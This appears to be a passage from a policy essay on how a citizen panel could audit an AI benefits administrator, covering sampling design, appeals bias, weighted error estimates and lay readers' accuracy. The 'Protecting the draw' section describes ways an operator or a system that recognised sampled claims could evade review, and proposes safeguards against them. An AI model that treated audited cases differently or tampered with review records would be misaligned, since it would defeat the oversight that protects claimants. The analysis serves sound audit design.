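The panel should be able to order more reading when its first sample raises concern. Suppose the public tolerates an error rate of 2 percent, or about 24 errors in 1,200 readings. If the panel ordered a wider sample whenever it found 33 or more errors, an administrator exactly at the limit would trigger one by chance about once in 20 years. If the true rate were 3 percent, the panel would have about a 70 percent chance of finding that many errors, and at 4 percent it would almost certainly do so.

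A threshold based on the total number of errors would miss many systematic mistakes. An error that affected one claimant in 200, such as refusing everyone who had tried a job and given up, would appear only about six times, far below the threshold of 33. The panel needs a second trigger for any fault that appears in two or three rulings with the same facts. It could then draw 300 more rulings of that kind at random. Reading them would take the panel 50 sitting days, a quarter of its year, unless a reserve panel did it. Someone other than the administrator would have to search the records for similar cases, because the administrator could leave out the worst ones.

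The second trigger would often raise false alarms, since two isolated errors can look alike, but checking them would only take reading time. The panel could therefore order a wider sample on weak evidence. Stopping a rule or reopening old cases should require stronger evidence.

### Suspending a rule

If the wider sample confirmed the fault, the administrator would go on refusing people while its operators prepared their answer. At 50,000 wrong refusals a year, each week of delay would harm about 960 more people. The panel could prevent this if it had the power to suspend the rule. That would have been simple in Robodebt, where averaging was one explicit step in a calculation. An AI administrator might have no written rule about failed attempts to work, only a tendency to treat them as proof of fitness, and its operators might be unable to remove that tendency without affecting other rulings.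 The panel would then have to suspend a kind of decision. It could, for instance, forbid the administrator to refuse anyone who had tried a job and given it up in the past three months, and send those claims to human officials. If each official decided 500 claims a year, as Social Security's judges did in 2018, the 50,000 wrongly refused claims would need 100 officials, and the properly refused claims in the same group would need more.

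A mistaken suspension can also harm claimants. If their claims had to wait, those with no other income could go without money for months. If the government paid them in the meantime, it might later demand the money back from people who had spent it. Twelve citizens should not be able to impose either result for long on their own. A reasonable compromise would let them suspend refusals for about 60 days, while grants continued, and require a court to approve any extension. In *Zebley*, such a suspension could have spared many of the children refused between the two court rulings.

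### New decisions for everyone affected

Suspension protects future claimants, but the people already refused would need new decisions. Reopening their cases is the most expensive power and the one with the best precedent. Social Security had to write to half a million families and wait for replies, which left out anyone who had moved or did not understand the letter. An AI administrator would already have the files and could decide 500,000 cases again without asking anyone to apply. The cost would then be mainly the money owed, plus new medical evidence where the old file had too little.

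Since the same system made the original mistake, human officials should check a random sample of the new rulings before they take effect. The order should also say whether people can lose support as a result. If the administrator decides every case again, it will find some people who should never have received support, and a review meant to help those wrongly refused could take away income that others rely on, as the 1996 law did to many children. Reopening only the refusals avoids that, but the government then pays people it wrongly approved as well as those it wrongly refused.

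The panel should order rulings reopened only when a fault has been confirmed and clearly described, and a court should make the final decision, because an unjustified order could cost more than the panel saves by finding real errors. The description also determines who benefits. An order covering "people who tried a job in the past three months" would miss a man who had tried one four months earlier, even if the administrator had refused him for the same bad reason.

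## Who should choose the rulings that reviewers read?

A lay panel can suspend a rule or reopen old cases only after it has read some of the faulty rulings, so its ability to act depends heavily on how the 1,200 rulings it reads are chosen. The people who lost could choose them by appealing, or the panel or the operator of the AI administrator could choose them. A predictive model could flag the rulings most likely to be wrong, or the rulings could be drawn at random. Any method that favours some rulings over others creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the reviewed cases differ from the unreviewed ones.

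### The people who lost

Claimants know facts about their own cases that reviewers don't. A warehouse worker with a bad back knows that his lifting limit is 5 kilograms, so he will see the mistake at once if the ruling lists it as 50. *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (Hausman, 2016) explains that the economist Steven Shavell built a theory of appeals on this kind of knowledge. If people mostly appeal when they believe a decision is wrong, an appeal court receives the mistakes without having to search for them.

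Relying on appeals to choose the rulings works only if people with equally bad rulings are about equally likely to appeal. Hausman studied records of more than two million US immigration court cases from the early 1990s to 2014, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). He included only immigrants whom the government had not detained. Within the same court, some judges were up to three times as likely as their colleagues to order a deportation. If appeals evened out such differences, the Board of Immigration Appeals would have reversed the harsher judges more often, but neither it nor the federal courts above it did.

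Hausman's explanation is that harsher judges also decide sooner. Some judges let cases run up to two years longer, on average, than others in the same court. Immigrants need that time to find a lawyer and raise the thousands of dollars to pay for one, and those without a lawyer almost never appeal.

Suppose a patient judge orders 300 people deported and a hurried judge orders 600 deported, and 200 people in each group have lawyers. Everyone with a lawyer appeals and nobody else does. If 10 percent of the appealed orders are wrong in each group, the appeal board reverses 20 orders by each judge, and the two look equally good. But among the people without lawyers, the hurried judge may have wrongly ordered 100 of 400 deported, and the patient judge only 10 of 100. An AI administrator could decide every claim within minutes, so, like the hurried judge, it would leave people little time to find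 help unless the law required it to wait.

The group that rarely appeals, immigrants without a representative, has grown since Hausman's study. According to Eagly (2025), the share of pending immigration cases in which the immigrant had a representative fell from 47 percent in 2012 to 31 percent in 2024, which left almost 2.9 million people without one. Hausman proposed that the Board of Immigration Appeals also review a random sample of cases that nobody had appealed.

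People who wrongly receive something never appeal. In immigration cases the government can challenge decisions it thinks too generous, though it appealed less than a tenth as often as immigrants did. When it did appeal, the Board of Immigration Appeals reversed generous judges more often than harsh ones, so errors in the immigrant's favour came to light only because the government had a reason to complain. In Social Security cases, the government cannot appeal its own judges' grants to federal court. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, point out that claimants therefore choose all the cases that federal judges see, about 3 percent of what Social Security's judges decide.

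Reading only appealed refusals can also distort a reviewer's sense of what a normal case looks like, which Gelbach and Marcus call the baseline problem. A Social Security judge sees strong and weak claims, but a federal judge sees only refusals, so a claim that looks fairly weak to the first may look better than average to the second. Twelve citizens who read only appealed refusals would have the same problem, and would never see a case in which someone received support without qualifying for it. Gelbach and Marcus still defend appeals, because the people harmed by a bad practice will bring it to a court's attention with little effort from the court. A citizen panel could use appeals in the same way, to find practices to investigate.

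### Denials that nobody challenges

Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that the US government pays to cover about 33 million people, has unusually good data on appeals. The plans often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a step called prior authorization. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of them, or about 470,000, and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. The insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

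Probably fewer than four fifths of the unchallenged denials were mistakes. Doctors presumably appeal the denials they expect to overturn, and KFF notes that some appeals may succeed because the original request lacked a document. A random sample gives a better estimate. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The reviewers drew 250 denials at random from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage OIG Report Finds Improper Denials*. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

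That same year, patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 6 percent of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, roughly half of the wrongful denials would have stood. Estimating the share of wrongful denials from the success rate on appeal would have given a figure about six times too high, while counting only successful appeals would have given about half the true share.

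The problem is worse for some kinds of care. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term care after a hospital stay. Patients appealed 18 percent of these denials and won 95 percent of those appeals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The investigators also found that across all requests, not just appealed cases, insurers denied 40 percent of those from people already living in nursing homes and 11 percent of the rest. This gap doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, but a panel could follow up on it with a targeted sample.

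Newer figures are harder to use. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials of standard requests in 2025. The rules require insurers to publish that percentage but not the number of appeals it is based on. An insurer that reports zero successful appeals may have won every case or received none.

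Operators can influence appeals without touching the files, by deciding quickly, writing confusing letters or setting short deadlines. They can also concede strong appeals early. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to look harder at the first appeal. This helps patients, but the independent reviewer then sees mainly the denials that insurers expect to defend successfully. A law firm or campaign could also file thousands of similar appeals and fill a panel's year with one issue.

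### A panel that picks its own cases

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known panel that works this way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the Board. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures. According to Digital Journal, the Board began work in 2020 and reviews selected appeals against Meta's decisions to remove content or leave it up. Its rulings on those cases bind Meta, and it also makes non-binding recommendations. Meta also refers some cases to the Board and reports on them twice a year (Meta, 2025).

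A panel that can choose its own cases can concentrate on what matters most at the time. In 2024, a year of many national elections, the Oversight Board's interest in elections guided its choice of cases on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). The Board has also had influence beyond individual posts. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, with implementation or progress on 74 percent of them. The Board scored this progress itself but required proof from Meta.

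None of this shows how often Meta's decisions are wrong, because the Board did not choose its cases to be typical. A board that picks its own cases can also leave out a whole class of decisions for years. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes the Board's first review of a penalty against an entire account, which came about five years after the Board started work.

A review body that takes disputes as they come lets the public, rather than the reviewers, choose which rulings are read. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes between users and online platforms in the European Union, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Because users chose which cases to bring, this figure is not an error rate for the platforms. People can dispute a platform's decision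 to leave a harmful post up as well as a decision to remove one, but a benefits system has no obvious complainant when a claim is wrongly granted.

Even if the citizen panel were free to choose which rulings to read, it probably would not control the selection. It could not read enough of the hundreds of thousands of appeals a year to compare them, so staff or software would have to prepare a shortlist, and whoever prepared it would in effect decide what the panel read.

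### Operators, models and chance

The operator knows more than anyone about where the system struggles, such as which scans it misreads and which kinds of ruling changed after the last update, and could use that knowledge to choose rulings that expose faults. But an operator who wanted a good report could send the panel easy rulings, or only hard dilemmas in which either answer is defensible, while misread scans went unreviewed. Operators may also use selection to push results in one direction, as Social Security did when it chose judges for review because they granted many claims.

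A predictive model learns from old rulings that people have labeled right or wrong. It finds the features that the wrong ones share and scores each new ruling by how many of those features it has. Social Security uses such a model to pick the grants it must check before paying. The method finds more of the kinds of mistakes that reviewers have caught before. But if past reviewers always accepted refusals of people who had tried a job and collapsed, the model would score those refusals as safe. Using the administrator's confidence as the score would be worse, because it might be most confident about the mistakes it makes every time.

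Ho and colleagues warn that sampling heavily by one feature can concentrate review on claimants of one sex or ethnic group, and that officials who expect review of one kind of case may take less care with the others. The people who label the old rulings and select the features also have a lot of influence, mostly unnoticed, over what reviewers will find.

A random draw turns up each kind of error in proportion to how common it is, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Nobody can influence which rulings it selects except by tampering with the draw or the list of rulings. But it wastes reading time on routine cases with few errors and will usually miss a mistake that affects 100 people a year.

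### The Veterans Affairs dispute

In 2026, two ways of choosing cases gave opposite impressions of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). KSL published an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, into errors in gathering evidence for veterans' claims. The law requires VA to help veterans collect the records and examinations they need. VA recorded more than 66,000 failures to do so in fiscal 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. It introduced its Automated Decision Support tool in December 2021.

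Margarita Devlin, VA's senior benefits official, told a House committee in April 2026 that accuracy was rising. Her figure, close to 94 percent, was the highest in two years but below VA's target of 96 percent. It came from a sample of granted and refused claims in which reviewers scored each medical condition separately.

VA records an evidence error only when someone asks for a decision to be reviewed, so the count of errors depends on how many veterans ask. VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said that the number of denials going to higher-level review, one form of such review, had quadrupled from 2020 to 2026. If the number of errors had also quadrupled from its 2021 level, it would have reached about 264,000. Extra reviews could therefore account for most of the rise but probably not all of it, although the starting years differ slightly.

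The share of reviewed decisions that VA sent back for more evidence and a new decision also rose, from about 23 percent to 35 percent. More reviews alone cannot explain that, and Slaven did not address it when The Beam asked. If the extra requests had come from veterans with weaker cases, the share would have fallen. The increase is some evidence that decisions got worse, but it does not show why, and there are other possible explanations. Veterans or their lawyers may have become better at spotting decisions worth challenging, or reviewers may have become stricter.

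Neither set of figures separates the software's mistakes from those made by staff. The software handles only certain conditions, so the overall accuracy rate could be high even if the software had a serious problem. If a fifth of the sampled conditions had gone through the software, with 86 percent accuracy there and 96 percent elsewhere, the overall rate would still be 94 percent. The software could also be more accurate than the staff, and careless work elsewhere could have caused the complaints.

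Individual cases show that the software makes mistakes. In 2025 an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records, in an asthma claim that VA had refused without an examination. Employees in three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. Slaven said there was no evidence that it caused errors. The cases and complaints contradict him if he meant that it caused no errors at all, but they don't show whether the tool makes more errors than employees working without it.

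VA could settle the question by taking claims for conditions that the tool covers, preparing a random half with the tool and half without, and asking reviewers who didn't know which was which to check a random sample of each. With 600 claims in each sample, VA could measure the difference in error rates to within about three percentage points. Without random assignment, easier claims might go to the software and make it look better than it was.

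### Combining targeting with an honest estimate

A panel can concentrate on rulings that are likely to be wrong and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as it knows each ruling's chance of being sampled. Suppose a model picks out the riskiest million of the year's 10 million rulings. The panel reads 800 random rulings from that million and finds 80 errors, then reads 400 from the other nine million and finds four. Scaling each error rate to the size of its group gives an estimate of 190,000 errors, or 1.9 percent of all rulings.

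The raw error rate is 84 out of 1,200, or 7 percent. That figure is misleading because two thirds of the readings came from a tenth of the rulings. To correct for this, the panel calculates the rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of all rulings:

0.1 × 10 percent + 0.9 × 1 percent = 1.9 percent

The estimate is therefore 190,000 wrong rulings, with 100,000 in the risky group and 90,000 in the rest. Each risky ruling the panel reads represents 1,250 rulings, and each of the others represents 22,500. The panel found 20 times as many errors in the risky group as in the rest, but nearly half of the estimated errors are among the rulings that the model rated safer.

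The raw rate would also be useless for comparing years. If the next year the panel read 1,000 risky rulings and 200 others, it would expect to find about 102 errors, a raw rate of 8.5 percent, even though nothing about the administrator had changed. The weighted rate would stay at about 1.9 percent.

How the panel divides its readings affects the number of errors it finds and the precision of the estimate. The table assumes true error rates of 10 percent in the risky group and 1 percent elsewhere.

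| Readings from the riskiest 10 percent | Readings from the rest | Errors the panel would expect to find | Margin of error on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,080 | about 23 | 0.8 points |
| 300 | 900 | 39 | 0.7 points |
| 800 | 400 | 84 | 0.9 points |
| 1,200 | 0 | 120 | no estimate possible |

The first row is roughly what a plain random draw would produce. Moderate targeting finds more errors and is more precise. Heavy targeting finds more than three times as many errors with a small loss of precision, and the panel could use those errors to look for systematic mistakes. If every reading came from the risky group, the panel would find the most errors but learn nothing about the other nine million rulings.

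The weak point of the 800 and 400 split is that the second group contains only four errors, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 percent, or about 25,000 to 230,000 wrong rulings. A single mistaken judgement by the panel in that group would shift the estimate by 22,500, so specialists should recheck every error found there.

The panel can't estimate an overall error rate from appeals in this way, because nobody knows how likely a particular person is to appeal. It can still use appeals by drawing at random from both appealed and unappealed rulings, which statisticians call stratified sampling. This would also let the panel estimate how many errors affect people who never complained. Ho and colleagues note that in the veterans' board experiment, errors were about as common among unappealed cases as among all cases.

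### Protecting the draw

The first safeguard is a complete public register of rulings. An outside office would give each claim a number when it arrived and publish every number with the type of claim and the result, but no names. Claimants could check that their ruling was there. If the operator left out 1,000 embarrassing rulings and only one claimant in 100 looked, the chance that nobody would notice would be about one in 23,000. A careful operator might omit rulings on the people least likely to look, so the office should also compare the register with the applications it received and the payments that went out.

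The draw should take place after the rulings and the reasons for them are final. If the operator knew in advance which claims the panel would read, it could give them extra attention, and a system able to recognise those claims could treat them differently. If the reasons were not yet final, the operator could also rewrite a poor explanation once the panel had picked it. Publishing a hash of each ruling, as Colorado does for its lists of ballots, would expose any later change. With a monthly draw of 100 rulings, waiting for the rulings to be final would not delay the panel's work for long.

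Nobody should control the random number, or seed, that determines the selection. A panel could generate it by rolling dice in public, as election officials do, but only after the office has published the register, the groups and the selection software. Otherwise an insider who knew the number could rearrange the list so that the draw missed an awkward ruling. Nobody should be allowed to roll again because they dislike the first result.

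The last safeguard is to choose some of the readings at random, regardless of the model's predictions or the panel's preferences. In the example, these are the 400 rulings from outside the risky group, and a rule should stop anyone from cutting that number to make room for more interesting cases. Suppose the operator designed the model to put only flawless rulings in the "risky" group. All 190,000 errors would be among the other nine million rulings, a rate of 2.1 percent, and the panel would find about eight in its 400 readings. Because those readings were chosen at random, the weighted estimate would still come out near 1.9 percent on average, though with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. But the panel would have spent 800 hours on sound rulings and found eight errors instead of 84, so an office independent of the operator should build the model.

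The panel could also keep some readings for cases that its members, journalists or the public wanted it to examine, which might well include the most important ruling of the year. It should take these readings from the 800 targeted ones and leave them out of the error rate. If it used 100 this way, the other 700 would still be a random sample of the risky group.

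## Can lay readers tell a wrong ruling from a right one?

Even a perfectly drawn sample will give a misleading error rate if panel members overlook half the errors or see errors in sound rulings. But it is unfair to expect lay readers to match specialists exactly, because specialists often disagree with one another.

### How far trained judges disagree

*Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals* (Krent and Morris, 2016) reported that one Social Security judge granted 89 percent of claims and another granted 19 percent. A similar gap appeared in fiscal 2023, when two judges in one office granted 91 and 21 percent, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Among the 1,062 judges who handled more than 200 cases that year, the average allowance rate was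 57 percent, and rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent.

Social Security assigns cases in rotation, so judges in the same office should see a roughly similar mix. If the judges in either pair had decided the same 100 claims, they would have disagreed on at least 70, even if the generous judge had granted every claim the strict one did. Two people deciding by coin toss would have disagreed on about 50.

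Differences between claimants explain some of the variation in grant rates, but in 2017 GAO estimated that the rates could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points after holding constant various characteristics of claimants, judges and offices. The Inspector General's staff interviewed 27 hearing office employees, and 12 said that judges could read the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

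The Appeals Council still let stand more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed from most of the 24 judges at the two extremes, though for at least one judge it had reviewed only two decisions. A deferential reviewer can accept rulings from both a strict judge and a generous one. A fair test of lay readers is therefore whether they differ from specialists more than specialists differ from one another.

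### Measuring agreement

Ho and colleagues advise agencies to check that different reviewers apply the standard in roughly the same way. The obvious check is to give two readers the same rulings and count how often they agree. Suppose each reader flags 10 of 100 rulings as wrong:

| | Reader B flags the ruling | Reader B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A flags the ruling | 4 | 6 | 10 |
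| Reader A passes it | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 rulings, which sounds good. But if each had flagged 10 rulings at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because both pass most of what they read. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

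Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If reader A had passed every ruling without reading it, the two readers would have agreed on 90 rulings, but kappa would have been zero.

The same raw agreement means much more when less of it would be expected by chance. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three people with legal training compared pairs of AI-written legal arguments and chose a winner or called a tie. An AI evaluator matched their combined verdict 84 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.756. Chance would have produced only about 34 percent agreement.

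Legal experts do not always reach that level of agreement. Three experts in *LEXam* (2025) scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. They ranked the answers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.70, but their scores differed by nearly two points on average. Their agreement was 0.49 on a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more heavily. Two Greek lawyers did better in *GreekBarBench* (2025), where they scored the facts, the cited articles and the analysis separately. Their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The tasks differed too much to attribute the higher agreement to separate scoring.

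### Digital juries

Early experiments with lay panels concerned social media, where researchers proposed that juries of users decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same jury would treat similar cases alike. They changed members' pseudonyms between rounds so that people did not realise they had already deliberated together. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the view most members already held. Pooling the groups' views without deliberation made them less consistent. Earlier research had suggested that chance remarks early in a discussion would send the group in different directions each time.

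A jury can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always approving the refusal of people who had tried a job and collapsed. The finding suggests that members of a citizen panel should record a private verdict before they talk, so that an outsider can see how much the discussion changed their verdicts.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) studied whether the public would accept such a jury. Survey participants saw moderation decisions with a description of who had made them: a trained contractor, an algorithm, six experts, or six randomly selected Facebook users who had received training and reached a unanimous decision by video. The jury was hypothetical, so the survey could measure trust in the process but not the quality of jurors' judgement.

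*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem, whose judgement a machine should follow when people disagree. The method starts with examples labelled by people from different groups. A developer decides how many seats each group gets on a jury. The system models each labeller, draws many juries with that composition and predicts every juror's vote. It averages the votes within each jury and takes the median of the averages. Because the votes are predictions, the method cannot show what real jurors would decide after reading a file and arguing about it.

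It does make the choice of jurors visible, and for a phrase like "unable to work" that choice could decide the result. Suppose 70 percent of manual workers and 40 percent of office workers would support the warehouse worker's claim. A panel of nine manual and three office workers would cast 7.5 votes for him on average, and a panel with the proportions reversed would cast 5.7. Only the first panel would usually find the refusal wrong. Choosing jurors by lot prevents anyone from rigging the result, but a panel of twelve can still be lopsided by chance.

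### Can people see errors in AI answers?

An AI administrator would write fluent reasons for every ruling, including the wrong ones. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 288 people in Britain read legal advice on traffic, planning and property problems. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on an AI system's advice than on a lawyer's, and a second experiment repeated the result. In the third, they told the two apart more often than they would have by guessing. Because the experiments measured willingness to act, they do not show whether participants would have noticed a mistake.

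In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random correct answer would be rated higher than a random incorrect one only about 55 percent of the time. Participants' trust dropped by 1.4 points when they learned that an answer was wrong, so they cared about errors but had mostly failed to notice them.

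In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI legal advice. Only a minority described checking the advice, for example by comparing several AI systems. Others may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit are not representative of the public. Panel members would have an hour per ruling, colleagues to argue with and an explicit duty to look for faults. Those conditions should help, but none of these experiments tested them.

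Comparisons of lay and trained readers are also discouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 paid online participants each classify 20 texts using the instructions from a published research project. They consistently agreed with the original human coders less than AI models did. However, only about 11 participants worked on each project, and classifying texts for research is a narrower task than judging a ruling.

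*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts on conversations in which one person supports another. In one set of conversations, the crowd saw strong signs of a particular trait in 50 percent and experts in 20 percent. If the experts were right, the crowd wrongly saw the trait in at least three of every eight conversations that lacked it. Judging empathy is very different from applying benefit law, but a citizen panel with a similar false alarm rate would be useless for counting wrong rulings.

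### Why small reader errors matter

Suppose 1 percent of the administrator's rulings are wrong, and the panel flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the sound ones, which is much better than the crowd workers managed. In a random sample of 1,200 rulings, 12 would be wrong, and the panel would flag about 10 of those and about 59 of the 1,188 sound ones. It would flag 69 rulings in all, or 5.75 percent of the sample, and only about one in seven of those would be wrong.

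If the panel published its raw count, the administrator would appear nearly six times worse than it was. A rule that ordered a wider sample whenever the panel counted 33 errors would take effect every year even if the administrator never made a mistake, because the panel would be expected to wrongly flag 5 percent of 1,200 sound rulings, or 60. Real changes would also be hard to detect. If the true error rate doubled to 2 percent, the expected number of flags would rise only from 69 to 78, and chance alone often moves the count by eight.

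A panel that knows its own error rates can correct for them. The flagged rulings are the wrong ones it catches plus the sound ones it misjudges, and solving that sum for the true error rate gives:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of imperfect medical tests.

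The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the panel flagged 5.75 percent of rulings and assumed a false alarm rate of 4 percent, it would estimate that 2.3 percent of rulings were wrong. If it assumed 6 percent, the estimate would be negative. A mistake about the catch rate matters much less. Assuming 60 percent when the true rate was 80 would raise the estimate only from 1 to 1.4 percent.

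Even if both of the readers' error rates were known exactly, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 if readers never erred, so the panel could not rule out that the administrator made no errors.

### Planted cases

To learn its own error rates, the panel would have to read some rulings whose correct answers are already known. An office independent of the administrator could mix these planted cases into the ordinary reading. For example, it might change the warehouse worker's lifting limit from 5 kilograms to 50 in the reasons for a sound ruling, but not in the file, and record whether the panel noticed.

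Measuring the false alarm rate precisely takes a lot of reading. With 200 sound planted rulings, the margin of error on a 5 percent rate is about 3 points, far too wide to estimate a 1 percent error rate. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 planted rulings, more than the panel reads in a year. Planted cases are better at exposing large failures. If the panel flagged 60 of the 200, or missed nearly every altered lifting limit, the public would know not to rely on its figures.

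Slips are also easier to plant than bad interpretations. A changed number is clearly an error, but whether a refusal based on a narrow reading of "unable to work" is wrong depends on the judgment of the people who planted it. The office could use rulings on which several specialists had independently agreed, but those would tend to be easy, so the panel would make fewer mistakes on them than on ordinary rulings. Readers might also take more care with cases they guessed were planted.

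Specialists could instead recheck every ruling the panel flagged. At five and a half hours each, about what Social Security's judges spend on a whole case, 69 flagged rulings would take one specialist roughly ten weeks. The recheck would remove false alarms without anyone having to know how common they were. If it confirmed 10 errors, the panel would divide 10 by its catch rate of 80 percent and estimate that about 12 of the 1,200 rulings were wrong. But specialists disagree too, and this arrangement would let them make the final decision on what the founding text means.

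### Two panels on the same ruling

Two panels could read the same 1,200 rulings separately and count only those that both flagged. Suppose 12 of the rulings are wrong, each panel catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound rulings, and the panels' mistakes are unrelated. Both would flag 64 percent of the wrong rulings and 0.25 percent of the sound ones, or about eight real errors and three false alarms. The share of flags that are real would rise from 14 percent with one panel to 72 percent with two, but this would take twice the reading and miss more errors.

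The calculation fails if the panels make the same mistakes, and they may well do so. Both could wrongly flag a ruling that refuses a sympathetic claimant for a sound but harsh reason. If half of one panel's false alarms recurred in the other, both would flag 2.5 percent of sound rulings, and only about one shared flag in five would mark a wrong ruling. Both panels could also accept the same fluent but false explanation, and comparing their answers would never reveal the error.

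The panels' kappa would be a poor guide to their usefulness. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 90 percent of rulings but have a kappa of only 0.10, even though each caught four in five wrong rulings. When wrong rulings are this rare, most flags are false alarms, and the two panels seldom raise the same ones. A high kappa could simply mean that both panels had the same prejudices.

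*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) divided seven Korean lawyers into two groups, gave both the same AI-written answers and forbade contact between the groups. For each of 300 legal issues, the lawyers judged whether the answer covered the issue and reached the correct conclusion, rather than grading the answer as a whole. Citizen panels could use the same method, though they would need simpler questions.

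### Narrower questions

To decide whether a ruling is wrong, a lay reader has to check the facts, the law and the reasoning at once. The panel could instead answer several smaller questions, such as whether the ruling mentions every injury the claimant listed. But each question gives readers another chance to object to a sound ruling by mistake. If they did so 2 percent of the time on each of five questions, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would wrongly object to almost 10 percent of sound rulings.

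Checklists may also work badly for judging overall quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored the answers against detailed checklists and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the checklist scores, and took less than half the time. Individual comparisons matched the intended order only about 67 percent of the time, so the high correlation came from combining many of them.

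A citizen panel could use the method by reading two rulings on nearly identical facts, one a grant and one a refusal, and deciding which fits the founding text better. The panel would not have to decide how bad a ruling must be to count as wrong, which readers can disagree about even when they have the same opinion of the ruling. But a preference does not show that either ruling is unlawful, so the panel could not turn comparisons into an error rate. The lawyers' results also may not apply to laypeople.

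### What lay readers can and cannot judge

The evidence is clearest on medical facts. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?*, which covered medicine and two other topics, could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The panel should leave medical questions to specialists who can check the file.

Cross-references are probably just as hard for lay readers to check, though the evidence comes from experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber, and all of them failed the written judgment. Their judgments looked correct at first even to the examiners, but earned no marks for their use of legal provisions. Newer models may cite the law more accurately, but the lesson about readers still holds, since professional examiners had to look up the provisions to find the faults. A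 clerk could give the panel every cited clause, but its members would still not know about an exception that the ruling wrongly left out.

Lay readers may do better at judging whether the reasons answer the person's case. If the warehouse worker says that he cannot lift and the ruling discusses only how far he can walk, a reader can see the gap without legal training. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and two papers give reasons for caution. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), 16 people without legal training rated their own ability to read court judgments at 1.71 out of 5. Legal experts in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) said that laypeople describing their injuries "just focus on broken bones". Panel members might likewise notice that a ruling ignored a fracture but not that it ignored a painkiller's side effects.

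The case for lay readers is strongest on whether the words of the founding text can support the administrator's reading. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an earlier study by Sommers and Furth-Matzkin, who asked laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions about contracts. Both groups ranked the situations in the same order, but laypeople were more willing to find that someone had consented and that the contract was enforceable. If the same held for "unable to work", a lay panel would agree with lawyers on which of two refusals was harder to defend but disagree about where to draw the line. When the panel objected to a refusal that lawyers would accept, lawyers might call it a false alarm, but the panel could equally have caught the loss of ordinary meaning it is there to catch. The study used short questions about contracts, so it only indirectly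 supports letting twelve citizens interpret a constitution.

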